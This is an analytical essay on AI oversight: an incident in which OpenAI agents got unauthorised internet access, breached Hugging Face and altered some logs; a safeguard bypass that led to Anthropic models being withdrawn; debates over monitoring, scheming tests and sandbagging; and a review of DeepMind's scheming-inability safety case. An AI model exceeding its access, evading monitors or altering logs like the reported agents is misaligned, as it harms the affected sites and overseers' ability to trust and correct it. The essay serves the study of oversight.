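An internal OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, fixed the faults they knew about and let testing resume. The people leading the response did not realise what the earlier observations meant. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own models only on July 20. A company whose safety case relies on noticing misbehaviour quickly should find this sequence more worrying than the software faults.

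OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It strengthened the isolation of its research systems and began training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken. It also required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.

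Under another new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, by contrast, work continued until somebody understood the problem.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also plans to review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. The plan followed the UK AISI incident and another on July 29, in which a misconfigured test by Irregular let OpenAI models reach and exploit a real website.

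#### What outsiders could check

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly that their actions might be unauthorised. But for its review of the incident, the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring specifically for this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the incident is an easy test for them. The monitors also depend on written reasoning, which became less informative with Astra. OpenAI responded to that loss mainly by adding more monitoring.

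In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Internal experiments often lack both, so the public may be using the safest version of a model.

The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening, says two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and took no payment. Greenblatt reports that agents changed some logs, though the investigators saw no successful change to the source of their transcripts.

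The independent investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned remedies. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's assurance that the fixes will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's broader proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

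### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on an "if-then" commitment, which ties a promised response to a capability threshold. The change did not follow an accident. According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the question underlying such commitments is which capabilities a developer would be unprepared to handle safely today.

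In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic made this commitment without requiring other companies to do the same.

Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now commits to regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to TIME, the company also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

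Anthropic argued that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, warned in the same report that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic could also have foreseen in 2023 that its rivals would not stop. A promise to pause matters mostly when pausing would hurt the company, so that harm is a weak reason for withdrawing the promise.

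#### What the old rule assumed

The old rule assumed that Anthropic could measure danger clearly enough to know when to stop. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluations were a large part of Anthropic's policy, as well as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. That assumption has since become harder to defend. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 level, but was uncertain about that judgement.

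It did not strictly assume that rivals would stop. A later version of the old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk. But the benefit of a pause does depend on rivals. Suppose that continuing would add an amount of risk R. If Anthropic paused, competitors would take over a share f of the work and do it k times as dangerously. The pause would then change the total risk by

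fkR − R,

so it would reduce risk only if fk is less than 1. With invented values of 0.5 for f and 1.5 for k, the pause removes a quarter of R. If f is 0.9, it adds 35% of R instead. Anthropic's argument is strong if fk is close to 1 or higher, but nobody has measured either number.

OpenAI held back some of its training in the summer without waiting for competitors to do the same, so a leading developer can evidently tolerate a temporary pause. But the pause was partial and followed a public embarrassment, and it doesn't show whether total risk fell.

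The problems Anthropic cited have different remedies. If thresholds are hard to measure, a developer can stop earlier, when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed one. OpenAI did something like this when it restricted internal work on Astra before it had proof of danger. If rivals are the problem, a developer can promise to pause when certain competitors do. Anthropic's new condition about leading the race partly addresses the problem of rivals, because a leader has the most room to slow down. But Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the condition is met, and it would never require a developer in second place to delay. Anthropic's stated reasons justified rewriting the old rule, but not giving up so much of it.

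### Telling a revision from a lowered standard

| Response | UK AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Highest-risk cyber evaluations | Some training of its latest models | None |
| Replace the evidence | Replays of the incident | Smaller training runs before the largest one | Regular risk reports |
| Add another safeguard | Network controls and live monitoring | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and faster escalation | No direct substitute for the pause |
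| Relax the rule | No | No | Yes |

All three institutions chose how to respond, whereas in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. When an institution revises its own rules, outsiders need a way to judge whether the new rules are better or just easier to meet.

One useful check is to apply the old and new rules to the same past models. A rule based on unclear measurements will sometimes stop a safe model and sometimes pass a dangerous one, so a revision that corrects for this should make some past decisions stricter and others more lenient. If every changed decision allows the company to train or release a model that the old rules would have stopped, the company has lowered its standard, even if it was right that the measurements were unclear.

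It also matters whether an institution makes specific commitments before it goes ahead. UK AISI published its three changes in August, while its riskiest tests were stopped, and reported on each when it resumed. It still judged its own work, but readers could compare what it did with what it had promised. OpenAI's August account lists many new controls but not how much evidence of alignment would be enough to start its largest run. This makes it hard to tell later whether the run began because the evidence was good or because the delay had become too costly.

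A revised rule should also state a condition under which the institution must still stop. Risk reports alone don't set one. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to pause just because an outsider disagrees with a risk report, as METR did over automated research. Anthropic could strengthen its case by saying which of its models since February, if any, the old rule would have stopped, and what it did about the risk instead.

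## How oversight works when the parties disagree about what a system can do

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one of the company's models was safe for public use, and the government forced two models off the market for 18 days. Both sides accepted that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, but they disagreed about how dangerous that was. No independent body had the job of deciding.

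### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach the dangerous abilities.

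Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past these safeguards within about two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then to the Treasury Secretary.

The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

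#### What each side disclosed

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. Reporters who obtained the letter found that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises the administration, said publicly that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

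Anthropic published much more, nearly all of it in its own favour. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that withdrawing models over a bypass like this would stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

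Anthropic later retested the Amazon findings on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. On June 30, it also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out of its first statement. Every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These results support Anthropic's argument, but outsiders learned of the exploit code only on the day the controls ended.

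Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the bypass did not unlock the model's most dangerous abilities and that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model less useful to defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to drop the controls. They accepted that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not that the models were uniquely good at it.

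#### Who was entitled to decide

Congress had not given anyone clear authority over the release of AI models, and a June 2 executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government in advance. Lutnick relied on export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies and a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use.

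Both were new in this setting. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

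On June 18, four members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick which tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade the department to lift the controls and who would decide. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, as the place that does such assessments.

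Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. The company and the administration might therefore have accepted the same decision from a body whose evidence both could examine.

#### What changed before the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again because "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the terms. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

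By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The bypass was more fixable than Moussouris had thought, but the fix had the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these changes made the underlying model less capable.

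According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought this of the old safeguards in June, the case for an immediate worldwide shutdown was weak. But safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one serious gap. Without CAISI's results, outsiders can't tell whether the government thought it had found one.

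### Why agreeing on values is not enough

Suppose harm from a model would cost 100, and a restriction that costs 5 would prevent it completely. If p is the chance of harm, the restriction is worthwhile when

p × 100 > 5,

so when p is above 5%. A party that puts the chance at 1% expects to lose 1 without the restriction and should not pay 5 to avoid that. A party that puts it at 20% expects to lose 20 and should pay. They can agree about how bad the harm would be and how much the restriction costs, and still oppose each other.

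Anthropic's argument about other models affects how much harm a restriction prevents. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model prevents only a fraction e of the harm, and the threshold rises to 5 / (100e).

| Share of the harm that restriction prevents | Restrict if the chance of harm is above | Party at 1% | Party at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | No | Yes |
| 50% | 10% | No | Yes |
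| 20% | 25% | No | No |

Even a worried official should therefore leave the model unrestricted if the restriction would prevent only a fifth of the harm. A defender of the order could reply that the bypass mattered mainly because it suggested there were others. If one team got past the safeguards in two days, a more determined one might reach abilities that no other model had. But testers had spent thousands of hours before the release looking for a bypass that worked broadly, and had not found one. Both arguments are reasonable, and they lead to different values of p and e.

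More testing helps only if the parties agree on how good the test is. Suppose harm will occur only if the model has a certain ability, and the model fails a test for it. By the formula used earlier for failed tests, the result would change the decision of the party at 20% only if that party put the chance that the test reveals the ability, when the model has it, at 79% or more. The parties would do better to agree on that figure before they see the result, when neither knows which figure will help its case.

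Later events may not settle the disagreement either. If the model is released and nothing goes wrong, both the party that put the risk at 1% and the party that put it at 20% saw the outcome they thought more likely. If the model stays restricted, nobody finds out what would have happened.

Parties that distrust each other also give less weight to each other's evidence. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. Officials were annoyed that Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model beyond a list they had approved, and one of them dismissed the reviewer, Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat". Some scepticism was fair because Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, but the reviewer's politics had no bearing on what Fable 5 could do.

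A less burdensome safeguard can sometimes end a dispute about probabilities. If a safeguard imposes a burden of 0.5 and prevents all the harm, both parties should accept it, because it is justified whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%. The new classifier was such a compromise, since a few more refused requests inconvenienced users much less than losing the model would have.

### Four disagreements among experts

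Experts also disagree about which methods of oversight to trust. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for the report in which it concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. It recorded four disagreements among them that affect what developers should do.

Parties disagree about whether latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal values without writing it down, will replace reasoning in text. If it does, monitors that read the chain of thought will lose most of their value, and developers should be investing in replacements now. Redwood Research (2026) wrote in September that companies were beginning to explore designs with latent reasoning. It wants them to report regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their designs allow. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Astra became much harder to monitor while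 still reasoning mainly in text.

Developers who monitor a model's actions can also block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again. If that prevents serious harm, a developer can use a model whose aims it does not fully trust. Otherwise the developer needs strong evidence before release that the model's aims are good, which is much harder to get. Taylor and colleagues treat monitoring of actions as a minimum that is not sufficient by itself, and say it works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. That seems right, because a developer can learn little from a system's actions when the system deliberately does poor work.

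Researchers disagree about whether staged tests of misbehaviour mean anything. Some critics think that models in these tests are only following the story they have been given. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, argues in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that scheming requires intent, so the model has to act of its own volition. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, replies that the criticisms apply to fewer studies than a quick reader might think. Part of the disagreement is about the word "scheming". A model that leaks data because it is playing a part has still leaked the data. Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do in a different situation, which a developer needs to know before release.

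Developers can train models to be honest or to confess to misbehaviour. Many of the experts thought that, with enough work, this training could become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less informative. But a model might learn to be open only in situations that resemble training. To check for this, a developer needs other evidence of what the model did, so Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative sources of evidence out of training.

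Someone who expects hidden reasoning has to rely more on actions or on training for openness. If they also think staged tests are meaningless, they have little way of showing before release that the training worked. A developer could have good reasons for each of these views and still end up with almost no evidence it accepts.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

UK AISI's ratings of the risks to oversight apply only until AI fully automates AI research and development, and forecasters disagree widely about when that will happen. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

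The two forecasts may define automation differently, but the forecasters also disagree on questions that are more alike. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If automation comes in 2027, a method of reading models' internal activations that needs three more years of research will be ready too late to help. Developers should then protect the methods that already work, even if that means turning down a more efficient design. If it comes in 2040, there is time to develop replacements, and the disadvantages of refusing better designs will build up for more than a decade.

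The date of automation also affects how soon people must hand oversight to AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives reasons to think automation could improve oversight. Researchers could have more time for it, and AI agents leave logs and can be watched continuously, which human employees would not accept. But the people in charge may be unable to check the AI overseers, a problem that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* already identifies in developers' internal use of AI. Anyone who expects automation next year should want a way to test AI overseers now, while people can still do much of the work themselves.

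Some choices don't depend on the forecast. Keeping full logs and tracking how well monitors work would be useful whether automation is one year away or fourteen, and both take little effort compared with redesigning a model.

### Building a common factual basis

Joint testing gives the parties some of the same evidence. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share access to them. The US government and UK AISI both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The dispute happened anyway, because nobody had agreed in advance what kind of bypass would justify withdrawing the model.

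Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's bypass would probably score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's retests are right, and fairly high on the last, since Moussouris found it simple. The June 30 proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, so it would not have settled the dispute. Another weakness is that a bypass that unlocked help with a serious attack would score low on the first criterion if every developer's models could give that help, even though the attack would be just as dangerous. The companies that write the scale would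 also use it to score bypasses of their own products. Anthropic promised to start applying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe bypasses, but the proposal did not say when a developer should withdraw a model.

#### What evaluators should disclose

Shared tests are of limited use if the parties can't tell how the evaluators ran them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 does not show that it is better. The interval covers only chance variation between similar questions, so it would not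 reveal that the evaluators had given both models too little time.

In the Fable dispute, neither side met this standard in public. The government published no method or results. Anthropic named the models in its retests but did not say how many attempts each one made, and it had an interest in the outcome.

Publishing everything would also have been a mistake, because a detailed account of a bypass shows readers how to repeat it. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer. That would have suited this case. A trusted body could have seen Amazon's whole report and the government's assessment, then told the public whether weaker models could do the same things. It would have needed to be independent of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and issued the order.

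Access inside a company can settle some questions without any test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators check how a developer has configured its classifiers and which of its agents' activities the monitors cover. People with access to the system can check whether a monitor covers a certain product, so they should rarely need to argue about it. The paper also suggests testing whether written reasoning is still a reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

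#### Expert reports and shared errors

The International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence, and the Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities, try to establish common ground across countries. Neither recommends a particular policy. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed that urgent research is needed on AI systems' awareness of being tested and on the use of AI to oversee other AI systems. Such agreement among competitors is useful, but it would not have settled whether Lutnick should restrict Fable 5. Documents like these also take months to prepare, while the officials in June made their decision in about a day.

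Agreement among experts can also entrench an error they share, because the more often a claim appears in official reports, the less likely a regulator or a young researcher is to test it. The two reports are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first International AI Safety Report and sits on the Consensus's steering committee. Mindermann was scientific lead of the first report and a lead writer of the Consensus, and he co-authored one of the studies in dispute. A claim that appears in both documents may therefore have come from the same few people. This overlap is not improper, since the field is small and these are leading researchers in it.

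A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Another 900 experts with the same correlation would barely improve on that, so someone organising a panel should look for people with different training and sources of evidence before looking for more people.

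Averaging opinions can also hide how much the result depends on the averaging method. If the parties are again at 1% and 20% and the threshold is 5%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, which favours restriction. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds by taking the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, which average to about 1 to 20, or 4.8%, which favours not restricting the model. An official who received only one of these averages would think that the experts had settled the matter. It would be better to give the official both original estimates, the reasons for them and the test result that would change each party's mind.

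## How the assumptions behind a safety claim can be found and tested

A risk estimate is easier to test when its reasons are written out as a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The car industry and healthcare have since adopted them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

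A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a clinic claims that its booking agent cannot leak medical records. Its evidence is that an engineer tried to open the records database from the agent's account and failed. The argument is that an agent can leak only what it can read. The argument also depends on a side-claim, that the agent could not find records anywhere else. If a doctor has pasted part of a record into a calendar entry that the agent can read, the side-claim is false and the agent can leak that part, even though the engineer's test was accurate.

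The calendar entry is a defeater because it shows that the claim is false. A defeater can also remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false, for example if the engineer tested the wrong account. Reviewers look for defeaters by asking what would make each step, including any unstated ones, fail.

To weigh a piece of evidence, they can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

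likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a model that knows nothing about its situation would fail a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model that does know about its situation would fail 60% of the time because the tests also require skill with unfamiliar tools. Failure is then about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks this knowledge. A reviewer who was 50% sure that the model lacked it should be only 61% sure after the model fails.

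### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They did not have to show that the model's aims were good, only that it could not do much damage if they were bad. The argument has two premises:

1. **A scheming model would need both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm.** Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. DeepMind cited expert consensus that a scheming model needs at least a basic level of it. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. DeepMind argued that the model would need as much of it as the most skilled people have, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else from causing severe harm and the company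 would oversee AI at least as closely as its staff.
2. **Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of them.** The evidence is a set of five stealth challenges and 11 situational awareness challenges.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

In one stealth challenge, the model answers customer support tickets. It can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, but it fails if an overseer catches it. In the awareness challenges, the model usually has to notice that a setting limits what it can do and then change that setting. For example, to write an angry email, it may have to turn off a filter for swear words.

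In Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges, with success rates of about 44% and 35%, similar to people's. It solved two of the 11 awareness challenges and never succeeded on eight in 50 attempts. Google concluded that the model's capabilities were still low enough to rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row may still succeed occasionally. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 60% of 50-attempt tests. If a company then ran it in 10,000 similar situations, the model would succeed about 100 times.

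### The outside review

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and relied on its published documents.

The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. The team then drew up a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, checked the logic and weighed the evidence. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural bias towards finding it safe.

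Their list has 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind still expected its case to hold for the near future, but did not estimate how much risk the unanswered doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it before they could test the main claim. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They were plainly right to object to the missing definition, but DeepMind could answer the objection by adding one.

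#### Whether ordinary oversight prevents severe harm

The premise about human employees is a more serious problem. DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

They offered two main counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

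Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold, so it doesn't refute the premise, but CrowdStrike's exceeds the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the CrowdStrike crash was an accident, while its argument concerns deliberate harm, but an employee could have submitted the same update to cause the crash deliberately, with only the motive to hide. A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, may be the best of the three because ordinary oversight failed against someone who was deliberately evading it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had concealed.

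All three examples come from other companies. Google may have better controls, but DeepMind would have to describe them to use that defence. It did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not show that oversight of AI would work as well as oversight of people. AI systems act faster than people and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

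This objection succeeds, and it greatly weakens the case. Without the premise about employees, nobody knows how much stealth a model would need, so Gemini's performance might have been enough even though it fell short of the best people's. The case then depends on the model's lack of situational awareness.

#### What the tests could show

The 11 challenges provide less evidence about awareness than 11 distinct tests would. Nine of them test much the same thing, whether the model realises that it has to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the challenges because it gives up easily or handles the tools badly, as in the example with the likelihood ratio.

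A model in use may not need to discover its situation, because its instructions, its notes from earlier sessions or a document from a colleague may describe it. DeepMind tested whether the model could find such facts in a single session, so a model could fail the tests and still be dangerous if it used facts it had been given.

DeepMind also took no steps to rule out sandbagging. This matters especially for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some of it to recognise a test and underperform on it. There is no sign that this happened. If Gemini had been hiding its ability in general, it would be odd that it matched people on two stealth challenges.

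The reviewers rated how strongly the evidence supported six claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth challenges reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than people on them | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth in real use | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness challenges | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
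| Gemini lacks enough situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The support is weakest for DeepMind's inference from what Gemini did in the tests to what it could do at work. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements. They declined to give numerical ratios because choosing the numbers would have been too subjective, and two of them said weighing the evidence was useful mainly as an exercise.

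#### Objections that do not succeed

The reviewers also recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. This is logically unnecessary, because if severe harm requires both, lacking either is enough. The reviewers' examples of harm by a model with only one ability are instead objections to the first premise, that severe harm requires both.

Asking for both sets of tests is still a sensible precaution. Suppose each set has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the errors are independent, both sets are wrong 4% of the time. If half the errors have a common cause, such as sandbagging, both are wrong 11% of the time under the beta-factor formula (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1^2).

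Another objection is that safety-critical industries often require failure rates of about one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish because it would take about three billion trials without a failure. That is a good reason not to base a high-stakes release on such tests, but DeepMind had not claimed a failure rate anywhere near that low. The reviewers also faulted the case for lacking a hazard log and risk-reduction targets. A research paper does not need either, and the reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

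The argument as stated therefore fails, mainly because of its first premise. The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 was bad at finding and removing limits on itself in one kind of test. Even this conclusion would be hard to reach for its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, which has shown awareness of being tested.

### Applying the case somewhere else

A reviewer can also find hidden assumptions by trying to use a safety case in a different setting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. Over 12 weeks, team members played the engineers who write the safety case and the manager who has to rely on it.

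DeepMind's case was little help because RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the sum the reviewers had used to define severe harm. RobotCorp would also get the model without Google's oversight, on which the argument depended. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a control argument, which holds that safeguards would contain a dangerous model. Inability arguments that assume nothing about safeguards would be very useful to customers, but they think such arguments are probably no longer possible for the most capable systems. As evidence, they cite the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when breaking into Hugging Face.

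The team dropped the premise about employees, designed its own controls and searched the new case for defeaters. It listed 18 and closed only one, which concerned the dropped premise. It rated one defeater as highly severe because a set of four properties would be enough only if they shared no failure.

The team responded by changing RobotCorp's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This is better than rewording the claim until the objection no longer applies.

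Barrett and colleagues also looked for what they call felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision. Treating an AI system as an employee is one candidate. The team asked whether each was a harmless simplification, a useful assumption or a defeater. They then compared the case with British government guidance on human insider threats and found that they had not considered an AI system that influences employees, or one that helps a malicious employee gain access. A list of AI risks written by the system's developer might well have had the same gaps.

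### Declaring assumptions or stopping

The reviewers could examine DeepMind's argument only because DeepMind chose to publish it. Barnett and Thiergart propose making such disclosure a legal duty. Where regulation relies on tests, developers would have to publish and justify each assumption behind those tests, and outside experts would assess the justifications. Developers could withhold anything that would alert malicious actors to a new kind of attack.

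Regulators could then halt development if tests show an unacceptable danger, or if the developer fails to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

This would be a demanding standard. If ten independent assumptions each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. For a 99% chance overall, each would need to be about 99.9% certain. Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions and think developers cannot currently justify several of them, so applying the standard strictly would stop the development of high-risk systems now.

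Whether that rule is too strict depends on how dangerous the next models are, which the tests were supposed to establish. If the danger is small, the rule would ban useful technology because nobody can supply the required proof. A halt in one country could also shift the work to less careful developers elsewhere. A milder rule would let developers continue but require them to treat a model as dangerous whenever they could not justify the assumptions behind a safety claim. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August.

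Reviewing takes little work by comparison. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. If ten developers each submitted four cases a year and each case needed two rounds of review, the reviews would take 320 person-months a year, or about 27 full-time reviewers. Six people working full-time could finish a round in about three weeks, which would delay a release slightly. Reviews of whole systems with confidential evidence would take longer, and few people are qualified to do them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to review cases among the problems that developers and regulators still have to solve.

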